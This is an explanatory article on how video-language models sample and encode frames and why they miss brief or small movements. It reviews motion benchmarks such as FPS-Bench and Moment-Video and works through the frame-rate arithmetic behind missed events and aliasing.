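# How video-language models perceive fast and small motion

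## How a video-language model takes in a video

A video-language model is an AI system that takes frames from a video and some text, usually a question, and answers in text. People use these models to summarise recordings, search long footage for a particular moment, describe surroundings to blind users and answer questions about what happened in a clip. Most of them have a vision component that turns the frames into lists of numbers (vectors) and a large language model that then processes those vectors alongside the words of the question.

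Only a small part of a video reaches the model. Cameras usually record 24 to 60 frames per second (fps), which is the video's native frame rate. The rate at which the model receives frames, called the sampled frame rate, is often only 1 or 2 fps. A single frame is usually enough to identify a sport, but 1 or 2 fps may not be enough to tell whether a ball touched the line, whether an eyelid twitched, or which way an escalator is running.

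### Brief events, small movements and change between frames

A hypothetical ten-second clip illustrates the difficulties. It runs at 30 fps and 1280 by 720 pixels, so it has 300 frames. It shows a person clapping three times a second, for a total of 30 claps. The palms touch for 0.1 second (three frames) each time. At some point one thumb also shifts by 12 pixels, just under 1% of the picture's width.

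Suppose someone asks a model whether the palms touch in a video of a person clapping. The contact is a transient event, meaning a visible action or change that lasts a second or less, sometimes only a few native frames. If none of those frames reaches the model, its answer can only rest on what usually happens when people clap.

The thumb's shift raises a separate problem because it is small-scale motion, meaning movement over a distance that is small compared with the image regions the model encodes. Sending more frames does not fix this by itself, because the model may receive frames from before and after the shift and still encode them as nearly identical vectors.

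A single frame with a person's palms 20 centimetres apart cannot show whether the hands are moving together or apart. That depends on frame-to-frame change, the information contained in the difference between successive frames but not in any one frame. To detect it, the model has to compare several frames in the right order.

Real cases tend to mix causes of failure. In *The Escalator Problem*, Zhang (2025) gave leading models footage of moving escalators. The models recognised the escalators but named the wrong direction, described a static scene or answered that they could not perceive motion. This position paper gives a few illustrative cases and no error rate, so it shows that the failure happens but provides little evidence of how often. Zhang blames both sparse sampling and displacement between frames that is often smaller than the visual noise, without separating the two. A higher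 sampled frame rate would fix the sparse sampling, but it would make the displacement between frames even smaller.

### From the recorded file to the answer

Software first samples the video, keeping some of the native frames and dropping the rest, either at a fixed rate or by spreading a fixed number of frames evenly over the whole video. With a fixed number, the gap between frames grows with the length of the video. Zhang gives the example of a model limited to 64 frames, which gets roughly one frame every five seconds from a five-minute video. If the clapping clip were a ten-second stretch of such a video, the model would get about two frames of it. At 1 fps the clip supplies ten frames out of 300. These may miss every contact or make the hands appear still through aliasing, the false slower, reversed or frozen motion produced by sampling a movement too few times.

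Zhang considers sampling the decisive loss, since no later stage can recover a dropped frame. But the later stages also lose information from the frames that were kept.

The software then often shrinks the frames to save space. Halving the example clip's width and height, to 640 by 360 pixels, also halves the thumb's shift, to 6 pixels. Next, the software cuts each frame into patches, small squares often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and the model treats each patch as a single unit. With 14-pixel patches, a 640 by 360 frame needs 46 columns and 26 rows, rounding up, or 1,196 patches.

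The vision encoder turns frames into vectors for the language model, producing one vector per patch. For N sampled frames with K patches each, it outputs N × K vectors. Many systems run the encoder on each frame separately, so each vector depends only on patches from its own frame. Any comparison between frames, such as a thumb's position before and after a movement, therefore happens in the language model, which receives the vectors but not the pixels.

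The projector, a layer after the encoder, converts the encoder's vectors into the language model's input format. Around this point, many systems also merge neighbouring patches, typically two by two. The language model receives the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, each of which stands for one or more patches. In the running example, 1,196 patches become 299 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels of the shrunken frame, or 56 by 56 pixels of the original. The thumb's shift is about a fifth of a token's width.

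Some models also apply temporal merging, which combines visual tokens from several frames into fewer tokens. Some designs combine frames before the encoder runs, and others merge later. Alibaba's Qwen models merge frames in pairs. The code for estimating token counts in Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* divides the number of frames by two before multiplying by the tokens per frame, so each visual token represents the same image region in two successive sampled frames. If the palms touch in one frame of the pair and are apart in the other, a single vector has to represent both states.

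The language model receives one long sequence that contains the visual tokens and the tokens of the question. It writes its answer one token at a time, computing the probability of each next token from the video, the question and the text so far. Frames alone don't show how much time separates them. If hands are apart in one frame and together in the next, the gap could be a tenth of a second or ten seconds, so developers add timing information. Gemini's input includes a timestamp for every second, according to Google's *Video understanding*. Alibaba Cloud's *DashScope API Reference* explains that for several Qwen models, the frame rate setting controls how many frames the software extracts and also gives the model the interval between them.

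### The context budget

Every visual token takes up room. A model's context budget is the total number of tokens or pixels it may take in at once, and the video has to share it with the question and any other text. The cost of a frame follows from the steps above:

tokens per frame = (width ÷ 14, rounded up) × (height ÷ 14, rounded up) ÷ 4

A 640 by 360 pixel frame produces 46 × 26 ÷ 4 = 299 tokens. A full 1280 by 720 frame produces 92 × 52 ÷ 4 = 1,196, four times as many. Ten seconds of video then produces the following token counts, before any temporal merging.

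| Sampled frame rate | Frames | Tokens at 640 × 360 | Tokens at 1280 × 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fps | 10 | 2,990 | 11,960 |
| 2 fps | 20 | 5,980 | 23,920 |
| 10 fps | 100 | 29,900 | 119,600 |
| 30 fps | 300 | 89,700 | 358,800 |

The large models of late 2026 offer a budget of about a million tokens, which would hold some 56 minutes of video at 1 fps and the smaller size. At 30 fps, it would hold less than two minutes at the smaller size and about 28 seconds at full size. Merging frames in pairs doubles each duration.

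A model needs more frames to catch brief events and larger frames to pick up small movements, but both use the same input budget. A developer who raises the frame rate to catch two palms touching may have to shrink the frames, which makes a slight shift of the thumb even smaller in the image.

### Default settings at the end of 2026

The makers publish their settings for developers. Gemini and Qwen accept video files directly. OpenAI's models take still images, and the model page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists video as "Not supported". The image limit in the table comes from OpenAI's guide *Images and vision*, whose June 2026 version covers models up to GPT-5.5.

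| Family | Input | Default sampled frame rate | Main limits | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Video file | 1 fps, adjustable | 3 hours at low resolution, 1 hour at high, for a context of 1 million tokens | Google |
| Qwen | Video file or list of images | 2 fps, adjustable from 0.1 to 10 | 8,000 frames per file for Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7; 2,000 for Qwen3-VL-Plus | Alibaba Cloud |
| GPT | Still images | None; the developer picks the frames | 1,500 images per request | OpenAI |

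Google applies the 1 fps default to all Gemini models. The newest model named on its September 2026 page is Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each frame uses 66 tokens by default and 258 at high resolution, so the clapping clip uses 660 or 2,580 tokens, plus audio. Google does not explain how the tokens map onto the picture. If they divide a 1280 by 720 frame evenly, each token covers roughly 60 by 60 pixels at high resolution and 118 by 118 by default, and the thumb moves by a fifth of the smaller width or a tenth of the larger. Google warns that "fast action sequences might lose detail" at this frame rate. In September, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced that some Gemini models can now also choose their own frame rate.

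As of December 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* recommends three Qwen models: Qwen4-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Flash. All three accept videos of up to two hours. The company's Chinese-language guide, updated in November, also lists 2 fps as the default and uses Qwen4-Max in its examples. For fast motion such as sport, the company advises a higher frame rate.

The published formulas give a fairly exact account of how Qwen3.7-Plus processes the example clip. At 2 fps, the software extracts 20 frames. Each original frame has 921,600 pixels, more than the default limit of 655,360, so it scales them down to 1056 by 576. Each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels across a pair of frames, which makes 594 tokens per pair and 5,940 for the clip, plus two marker tokens. The thumb's 12 pixels shrink to about 10, less than a third of the width of the square that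 one token covers.

Longer videos fare worse because the limits override the developer's settings. Two hours at 2 fps would be 14,400 frames. That exceeds the cap of 8,000 for Qwen3.7 models, so the software spreads 8,000 frames evenly over the video and the rate falls to about 1.1 fps. The total number of pixels is also capped, and the estimating code divides that total among pairs of frames. Qwen3.7-Plus accepts at most about 235 million pixels, so each frame of a thirty-minute video at 2 fps gets at most about 130,000 pixels, or roughly 480 by 270. At that size, the thumb's shift is under 5 pixels. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba Cloud lists a somewhat larger total, about 268 million pixels, and no separate frame cap for video files.

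With OpenAI's models, the developer samples the frames. OpenAI's *Processing and narrating a video with GPT-4.1-mini's visual capabilities* (2025) shows the usual method: a short program reads the video file, extracts frames and sends them to the model as a batch of pictures. The developer has to add any timing information as text, but also controls the frame rate and size. Under the rules for GPT-5.5, a 1280 by 720 frame takes 920 patches (40 by 23, each 32 pixels square), and the higher detail settings don't shrink it. The limit of 1,500 images per request allows 25 minutes of video at 1 fps or 50 seconds at 30 fps. All 300 native frames of the clapping clip therefore fit into one request, at about 276,000 patches, and the thumb keeps its full 12 pixels.

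## What tests show about fast and small motion

Researchers compare video-language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of videos with questions and known answers. A correct answer is evidence that a model perceived a movement only if the model had no easier way to get it. One frame of the clapping clip is enough to tell that the person is clapping. A model takes a single-frame shortcut when it answers a question about a video from one still image or from general knowledge. A model that perceives no motion can score well on a benchmark full of questions that allow this shortcut.

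### Questions that need no motion

In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (2022), Shyamal Buch and colleagues found that models could do well on popular video question sets without using the order of events. Jie Lei and colleagues reported in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) that a model they trained on single frames outscored earlier systems trained on several.

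Later question sets had the same weakness, even when their task names suggested otherwise. MVBench, a widely used set of 4,000 questions, has a task called "Fine-grained Action". In *Lost in Time* (2024), Daniel Cores and colleagues showed that models could solve such tasks from one random frame or from shuffled frames. Some questions don't even require a picture. According to *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025), the open model PLLaVA-34B answered 37.0% of Video-MME's questions correctly without the videos. Video-MME is a general benchmark with four options per question, so random guessing would get 25% right.

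Three benchmarks from 2024 were designed to require information about how a video changes over time. TempCompass uses clips that have the same static content but differ in properties such as speed or direction. Vinoground pairs short videos whose captions contain the same words in a different order. TOMATO has questions about rotation, direction, speed and counts.

### Controls against shortcuts

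Most of the controls in newer benchmarks take something away from the model, to see whether its score falls.

| Control | What the testers do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Give the question and options without the video | Answers from general knowledge or wording |
| Single frame | Give one frame, or a handful | Answers from the static scene |
| Shuffled frames | Give the same frames in random order | Questions that don't depend on order |
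| Paired or reversed videos | Use two nearly identical clips with different answers | Answers from appearance, which is the same in both |
| Event removal | Delete the frames that show the key event | Answers from what happens before and after |
| Frame-rate filter | Drop questions that people can settle at a low frame rate | Questions that sparse sampling can handle |
| Shuffled options | Repeat the question with the options in other orders | A habit of picking, say, the first option |
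| Human reference | Have people answer the same questions | Questions that nobody can answer |

The simplest of these tests to interpret use pairs of videos. For example, a test might pair a video of an escalator going up with the same video played backwards. A model that recognises only the escalator gives the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists two newer benchmarks, TimeBlind and MVP, that consist of such near-identical pairs.

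Shuffling the answer options and requiring a correct answer under every order lowers the score expected from guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options is right one time in four, but it is right under four different orders only one time in 256. A model that consistently prefers one wording still passes about a quarter of the time, so text-only runs, without the video, remain useful.

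### Audits of existing benchmarks

*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) ran six shortcut tests on 24,416 questions from 14 existing benchmarks. Three replaced the pictures with text: the question alone, a transcript of the soundtrack, or captions of frames taken at regular intervals. The other three kept pictures but removed their timing. In two of these, models got only the middle frame or all the frames in random order. In the third, a program that ignored timing answered by matching still frames to the text.

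A question was flagged if all three models in any one test answered it correctly, which happened for 54% of the questions. Random guessing would flag only about 9%, so chance does not explain most of the 54%. Under a looser rule, where one correct model is enough, 92.7% of the questions would be flagged, but that figure means little because eighteen random guesses at a four-option question include a right one more than 99% of the time.

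Guessing scores 25.6% on the 11,332 questions that remained. GPT-4o scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.7%, with at most 128 frames at 1 fps. Lim and colleagues describe current models as barely better than guessing, which fits GPT-4o but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open models Qwen3-VL and Eagle2.5 scored about 34%, but both had also been used to filter the questions. The filter had removed questions that were easy for them, so their scores partly reflect that selection.

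Shuffling the frames flagged more questions than any other test, but it was also the least reliable. Of the 1,758 questions that only shuffling flagged, annotators checking by hand found that 804 did need the frames in the right order. A model can answer correctly on shuffled frames by luck or because it ignores order. An unchanged score after shuffling can therefore come from a weakness in either the question or the model.

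This ambiguity also affects the largest audit so far, *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined up to 300 questions from each of 115 benchmarks. On the 51 benchmarks tested with both shuffling and cutting, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B kept a median 96% of their accuracy with the frames in random order, and 78% with only a tenth of the video. Other results from the audit are easier to interpret. On 35 of the 115 benchmarks, models scored nearly as well without any frames as with the full video. This happened on 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and on 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect the cause is the language models that now write many of the questions, since these can leave patterns in the wording and the options. Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on a median 37% of questions when the options were reordered.

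Song and colleagues then assembled 840 of the hardest questions that passed their checks, and the newest models outscored human volunteers on them. With software tools for extracting, cropping and enlarging frames, GPT-6 Astra answered 79.3% correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 71.5%, compared with 55.0% for the volunteers. On the temporal questions, the scores were 83.7%, 77.7% and 68%, in the same order. All of these models worked from 2 fps copies of the videos, so the scores are good evidence that they can follow a sequence of frames but provide no evidence about how well they perceive motion that needs a higher frame rate.

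### MotionBench and FAVOR-Bench

*MotionBench* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark about movement itself, with 5,385 videos, most of them under ten seconds long, and 8,052 four-option questions. The questions cover which motion occurs, where things move, how the camera moves, which objects take part, the order of actions and how often a movement repeats.

For 4,922 of the questions, annotators first described everything that changed in a clip, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into questions. Hong and colleagues then gave several image models only the first frame and removed the questions that all of them answered correctly. Annotators wrote another 2,530 questions directly, for medical, sports and industrial clips. The last 600 use computer-rendered figures, whose movements are known in advance.

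| Model | Input | Overall (%) | Objects in motion (%) | Order of actions (%) | Repetition count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Text only | 33 | 37 | 42 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 fps | 50 | 67 | 40 | 22 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 30 frames | 55 | 69 | 40 | 37 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1 fps | 58 | 72 | 47 | 31 |

No existing model reached 60%, and the team's model, which used its own method of merging frames, only matched the best of them. Models were fairly good at naming the objects in a movement. Their counting was close to guesswork, and Gemini 1.5 Pro counted no better with the video than GPT-4o did without it. On the order of actions, Qwen2-VL-72B was the only video model to beat the 42% that GPT-4o scored from the text alone, so the filter evidently left some clues in the wording.

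Short clips were not much easier than long ones. Every model failed on 11% to 14% of the questions about clips of up to four seconds, and on 18% of those about clips longer than 18 seconds. The low counting scores are hard to attribute to perception because these models received 1 fps, or at most 64 frames, and at 1 fps aliasing can hide a repeated movement completely.

*FAVOR-Bench* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) filtered its questions more aggressively. Its 1,776 videos come from daily life, television series, animation and first-person cameras, and last 20.6 seconds on average. Annotators listed each subject's movements with start and end times, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 20,402 questions from these lists. Tu and colleagues deleted the questions that one language model answered without the video, then those that GPT-4o answered from five evenly spaced frames. This left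 12,096 questions, which a manual check reduced to 8,184.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the 21 models tested, at 49.9%. Guessing among the five options would score 20% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 48.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.7% and GPT-4o 42.1%. GPT-4o's rank is probably too low, because the filter had removed the questions it could answer from five frames. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at comparing details across several moments (54.9%) than at catching a detail at one moment (48.8%), and it was worst on camera movement (41.6%).

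Tu and colleagues also prompted the models to describe the videos in their own words, focusing on movement. GPT-4o graded these descriptions against human ones. Every model averaged below 5 out of 10 for both correctness and detail, and many descriptions still focused on the static scene.

### FPS-Bench and the frame rate a question needs

MotionBench and FAVOR-Bench use models to filter out easy questions, but a 2024 model can get a question wrong even if answering it takes only a few frames. *FPS-Bench* (Choudhury, Dandurand and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human annotators to measure the frame rate each question requires. An annotator starts with the video at 1 fps and raises the rate until the frames clearly confirm the correct answer. The question's minFPS is the lowest whole-number rate at which a person can consistently confirm the answer. In one example, a camera flash is absent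 from the frames at 2 and 4 fps but plainly visible at 14 fps.

The benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions on 554 YouTube videos. It includes only questions with a minFPS of at least 4, which is twice Qwen's default sampling rate and four times Gemini's, and the average is about 6.8. Older benchmarks have much lower averages: 2.73 for AirLetters, 1.9 for MotionBench, 0.8 for MVBench, 0.34 for Perception Test, 0.25 for EgoSchema and 0.1 for Video-MME. One frame every ten seconds is enough to answer a typical Video-MME question, so a model can do very well on that benchmark while missing every brief motion, such as a clap.

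Humans answered 72.2% of the FPS-Bench questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 31.8%, the open model Oryx 31.3%, Qwen3-VL-32B 30.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28.9%. These models are well behind the current generation. Choudhury and colleagues compare the scores with the 25% expected from guessing, but the supplement to *FPS-Bench* lists the same totals for a version with an extra "none of the above" option, where guessing would score 20%. With either baseline, no model scored more than 12 points above chance.

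The supplement also breaks the scores down by type of question. On counting brief separate events, such as flashes, 12 of the 14 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Sparse sampling can cause this because, if the frames skip the dark moment between two flashes, the two look like one and the model undercounts instead of guessing at random. Oryx had the best result in any category, with 48.6% on the order of actions.

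Video quality does not seem to explain the models' low accuracy. Most of the videos are 720p, but many are 480p or 240p, and the supplement reports no clear relationship between resolution and accuracy. The models may still have trouble with small motion, because the software often shrinks high-resolution frames too. None of these benchmarks sorts its questions by how far something moves, so they are better evidence about brief events than about small movements.

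Choudhury and colleagues report that slowing the videos down or sampling more frames did not close the gap with humans. They also report that GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall steadily as minFPS rose, and was lowest at around 7 fps. This second observation is weaker evidence, because a model that gets too few frames for any of the questions would show no steady fall either.

### Moment-Video

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough set of checks so far. It contains 1,000 questions on 1,000 videos of sports, animals, video games, screen recordings, factory work, natural phenomena and AI-generated scenes. Annotators picked a transient event, then wrote a question that depends on it. Two of them checked whether someone who missed the event could still work out the answer from what came before and after. In one game clip, the annotators masked the ammunition counter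 because its drop from 30 to 27 revealed that the character had thrown three blades.

For a sample of 300 questions, Liu and colleagues timed the 609 events that the answers depend on. The median event lasts 0.54 seconds, and 88% last a second or less. Half of the questions depend on two or more events. The median video in the benchmark lasts about eight seconds.

The questions fall into four types: 135 are about whether something happened or what changed (occurrence), 472 about how often something happened (counting), 308 about how an event unfolded (description), and 85 about what followed from an event (reasoning). For 764 questions, the model answers in its own words, and a language model judges the answer against the reference. The judge agreed with human graders about 97% of the time. The other 236 questions are multiple choice, and the model must pick the right option in every ordering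 of the options.

With this scoring, a model that guesses gets close to zero. Six models scored between 3.4% and 14.6% when given only the text, and each scored at least 9 points higher with the video. Liu and colleagues tested 34 models. The table shows some of the strongest, with GPT-5.4 for comparison.

| Model | Input | Occurrence (%) | Counting (%) | Description (%) | Reasoning (%) | Overall (%) |
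|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Video | 81 | 82 | 88 | 83 | 84.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro (ByteDance) | Maker's default | 50 | 31 | 47 | 42 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 fps | 33 | 20 | 33 | 34 | 26.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 fps | 26 | 16 | 37 | 31 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 fps | 21 | 19 | 32 | 27 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 fps, at most 50 frames | 21 | 12 | 30 | 29 | 20.4 |

The human figure comes from 15 people, who gave 300 answers covering 200 of the questions. It is a rough estimate, but the gap between human and model scores is far too large for that to matter. Some of the models' mistakes are also large. In one factory clip, a worker removes two plastic caps, and Qwen3.5-27B answered "One hundred caps."

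Seed-2.0-Pro's lead depends on how it receives the videos. It scored 39.6% with ByteDance's own processing, and nobody outside the company knows how many frames that supplies. When Liu and colleagues gave it at most 64 frames at 1 fps, as they did most other models, it scored 24.0%. The smaller Seed-2.0-Lite rose from 31.3% to 33.1% under the same change and overtook it.

Accuracy also varied a lot with the content. The 34 models averaged 45.5% on lightning, 16.3% on manual assembly, 10.0% on music games and 8.6% on everyday human activities. Long videos were harder. Seed-2.0-Pro scored over 41% on videos of up to 20 seconds, but correctly answered only one of the 21 questions about videos longer than three minutes.

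### Higher frame rates and shuffled frames

If the events fall between the sampled frames, a higher rate should help. Liu and colleagues ran four models at four rates.

| Model | 1 fps (%) | 5 fps (%) | 8 fps (%) | 16 fps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 |

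Both Gemini models gained about ten points by 5 fps and nothing reliable after that. The Qwen models gained between two and four points, but their frame limit also rose from 64 at 1 fps to 128 at the higher rates, which complicates the comparison. At 16 fps, 128 frames cover eight seconds, which is about the median video length. The software therefore dropped frames from roughly half the videos, and the model saw those at less than 16 fps.

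A cleaner comparison uses only clips short enough that no limit applied at either 1 or 8 fps. On 299 such clips, GPT-5.4's score rose from 17.1% at 1 fps to 31.8% at 8 fps. On sets of 200 clips, Qwen3.6-27B gained 7.5 points and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B gained 6.0. Qwen3.5-27B gained 0.5 points and InternVL3.5-30B lost 2.5, but changes that small on 200 clips are probably noise.

Liu and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether the models use the content of the extra frames. In one, they shuffled the frames of all 1,000 videos. In the other, they deleted the frames that show the key events, for the 300 questions whose events they had timed.

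| Model | All questions, in order (%) | All questions, shuffled (%) | 300 questions, complete (%) | 300 questions, events removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.3 | 19.4 | 30.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.4 | 19.2 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 17.8 | 15.4 | 20.7 | 13.0 |

Removing the frames that show the events lowered each model's accuracy by 8 to 15 points, so the models do use those frames. They still answered around 13% to 16% of the questions correctly, presumably from context, guesses and general knowledge, even though the annotators had tried to exclude all three.

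The effect of shuffling the frames depended on the question. Scores on occurrence questions stayed the same or rose slightly, which makes sense because a single frame can show that something happened. On counting, Qwen3.6-27B fell from 21.4% to 11.0% and Gemma 4 31B from 17.2% to 8.1%, so both models evidently use frame order when they count, though they count badly. InternVL3.5-30B, the model that gained nothing from a higher frame rate, lost only 2.4 points overall.

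### Wrong answers from sufficient frames

These results don't show how many errors remain when a model has the frames it needs. To find out, two annotators saw each of the 300 timed questions with its reference answer and judged whether the frames each model had received were enough to answer it.

| Model | Questions with sufficient frames at 1 fps | Correct among these (%) | Questions with sufficient frames at 8 fps | Correct among these (%) |
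|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 38.5 | 253 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69 | 31.9 | 291 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69 | 34.8 | 291 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 29.0 | 278 | 25.5 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 69 | 30.4 | 278 | 21.2 |

At 1 fps, the frames contained enough evidence to answer fewer than a quarter of the questions. At 8 fps, the four open models received enough evidence for 278 to 291 of the 300 questions but answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly. GPT-5.4, which was still limited to 50 frames, received enough evidence for 253 questions and answered 35.6% of those correctly.

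InternVL3.5-30B is the starkest example. At 1 fps, it correctly answered 20.5% of the 117 questions for which it had received none of the necessary evidence. At 8 fps, it correctly answered 21.2% of the 278 questions for which it had sufficient evidence. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the evidence seems to have made hardly any difference to this model's accuracy.

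Liu and colleagues also tried two methods that choose 64 frames for their relevance to the question. Neither consistently beat evenly spaced frames, and both missed more of the events. For 43 questions, the models received every frame of the original video, so missing frames cannot explain their wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B answered 13 of these questions correctly, Qwen3.6-27B answered 9 and InternVL3.5-30B answered 5.

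Part of the problem seems to be that models often fail to find the right moment in a video. Liu and colleagues asked three models to give the start and end times of the events behind their answers. At least one sampled frame fell inside about 97% of the events, but the models located all the necessary events for no more than 10% of the questions. Qwen3.6-27B answered 44% of questions correctly when it located all the events and 30% when it didn't. Lim and colleagues found something similar on slower material. When they told Eagle2.5 which part of the video to look at, its score on the questions without shortcuts rose from 35.0% to 50.8%.

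A weakness of the audit is that the annotators knew the reference answer, and it is easier to confirm an answer from a set of frames than to find it. Some of the questions with "sufficient" frames may therefore be harder than the label suggests. The 84.3% human score does not rule this out, because those people watched the video and not the sampled frames. The extra difficulty could explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains two thirds of the answers being wrong, and it does not apply to the 43 questions where the models had every frame.

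Missing frames explain some of the errors, since GPT-5.4 nearly doubled its score on short clips when it received more frames. The other errors must arise after sampling. Liu and colleagues examined only the input frames and the final answers, so their results do not identify the stage where these errors occur.

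## Frame sampling and the events that fall between frames

Sampling is the first stage that can lose a motion. It is also the only stage whose losses are predictable by simple arithmetic, from the length of the event and the gap between sampled frames.

### Fixed frame counts and fixed rates

When software spreads a fixed number of frames over a video, the effective frame rate is that number divided by the video's length in seconds. If the software instead samples at a fixed rate, the same formula applies once the video is long enough to reach the frame limit.

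Qu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?*, sampled video for the open model Qwen2.5-VL at 2 fps, up to a maximum of 768 frames, and compared this with a fixed count of 64 frames.

| Video length | 64 frames, evenly spread | 2 fps, at most 768 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6.4 fps | 2 fps |
| 1 minute | 1.1 fps | 2 fps |
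| 5 minutes | 0.21 fps | 2 fps |
| 45 minutes | 0.024 fps (a frame every 42 seconds) | 0.28 fps (a frame every 3.5 seconds) |
| 2 hours | 0.009 fps (a frame every 112 seconds) | 0.11 fps (a frame every 9 seconds) |

At 2 fps, the frame cap starts to lower the sampling rate once a video is longer than 6.4 minutes. For a 45-minute video, a developer who asked for 2 fps gets a seventh of that rate. With the 8,000-frame cap of the recent Qwen models, the rate starts to fall at about 67 minutes.

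Two models tested on the same video may have received frames sampled at very different rates. In *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025) tested small models under controlled sampling strategies and found that the effect of the strategy varied with both the dataset and the task. When each model uses its own strategy, their ranking partly reflects differences in sampling.

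### The chance of catching a brief event

Suppose the sampled frames come at a steady rate f, so that 1/f seconds separate each frame from the next, and an event of duration d starts at a random moment. If d is at least as long as the gap, some frame must land inside the event. If d is shorter, a frame lands inside only when the event starts less than d seconds before the next frame. Those starting times make up a fraction d ÷ (1/f), or d × f, of each gap. So:

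chance of catching the event = the smaller of 1 and d × f

Each palm contact in the clapping clip lasts 0.1 second. The chance that a sampled frame captures a particular contact is 10% at 1 fps, 20% at 2 fps, 80% at 8 fps and 100% at 10 fps. If the same contact happened once in a 45-minute video, the 64-frame scheme would have about a 1 in 420 chance of capturing it.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, call the product d × f the coverage ratio. A sampler that takes evenly spaced frames can miss an event if and only if this ratio is below 1.

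Questions that depend on several events are harder. The median event in Moment-Video lasts 0.54 seconds, so at 1 fps there is a 54% chance that a sampled frame falls within it. If the events are independent, the chance of sampling all of them falls to 29% for two such events and 16% for three. This partly explains why 1 fps supplied enough evidence for fewer than a quarter of that benchmark's timed questions.

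### Aliasing and the Nyquist condition

The formula assumes that an event's timing is independent of when the frames are sampled. Repeated movements can break this assumption. The person in the example claps exactly three times a second, so at 1 fps every frame shows the hands at the same point of the cycle, and they appear not to move. Because the palms touch for 0.3 of each cycle, there is a 30% chance that all ten frames show them touching and a 70% chance that none do.

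Under the Nyquist condition, a sampler needs more than two samples per cycle to recover a steady repeated movement, so three claps a second require more than 6 fps. Below this rate, the frames fit a slower movement just as well as the real one. The slower movement's rate is the true rate minus the nearest whole multiple of the sampled frame rate. At 4 fps, this is 3 − 4 = −1 cycle per second, and the minus sign means the movement appears to run backwards.

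| Sampled frame rate | Share of a clap between frames | Apparent movement | Chance of catching a given contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fps | 3 | Frozen | 10% |
| 2 fps | 1½ | One clap a second, direction undetermined | 20% |
| 4 fps | ¾ | One clap a second, in reverse | 40% |
| 5 fps | 0.6 | Two claps a second, in reverse | 50% |
| 6 fps | ½ | Three claps a second, direction undetermined | 60% |
| 8 fps | 0.375 | Three claps a second, as filmed | 80% |
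| 10 fps | 0.3 | Three claps a second, as filmed | 100% |

At 2 and 6 fps, the frames alternate between two opposite points of the cycle. If both points fall halfway through a swing, the hands look frozen at these rates too.

A clap looks much the same in reverse, so the visible error here is in the count. At 4 fps, even a perfect observer who went by the apparent rhythm would count 10 claps in the clip instead of 30. With other movements, the direction looks wrong. Suppose an escalator moves at half a metre per second and its steps are 40 centimetres deep, so 1.25 steps pass any point each second. At 2 fps, the steps advance by 0.625 of a step between frames. Because the steps look alike, the picture is the same as if they had moved back by 0.375 of a step, and the escalator seems to run the wrong way. Showing the true direction takes more than 2.5 fps, unless something breaks the repetition,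 such as a passenger standing on a step. Aliasing could therefore account for some of the wrong directions in Zhang's escalator tests.

### Contact, direction and count

Sampling above 6 fps recovers the rhythm of the clapping but does not guarantee a frame of any particular contact. The rhythm repeats 30 times, so frames from different claps can fill in different parts of the cycle, but each contact happens only once. At 8 fps the frames are 0.125 seconds apart and a contact lasts 0.1 seconds, so one contact in five falls between frames. If the person stopped a centimetre short on a single clap, the rhythm would be unchanged, and only a frame from that 0.1 second could show whether the palms touched.

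Some questions also need more than one frame of an event. One frame can show whether the palms touched, but determining the direction of movement takes two frames from the same swing. In each cycle the hands are apart for about 0.23 seconds, half of it opening and half closing, so the closing movement takes roughly 0.12 seconds. Guaranteeing two frames within that movement requires a sampling rate of at least about 17 fps.

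Counting events requires a frame in every event and in every gap between events, so the shorter of the two determines the frame rate needed. For the claps, the contact is shorter, and 10 fps is enough. If the palms stayed together for 0.25 seconds and parted for only 0.08, the count would need about 12 fps, even though each contact would be much easier to catch. Camera flashes separated by short dark moments have the same problem.

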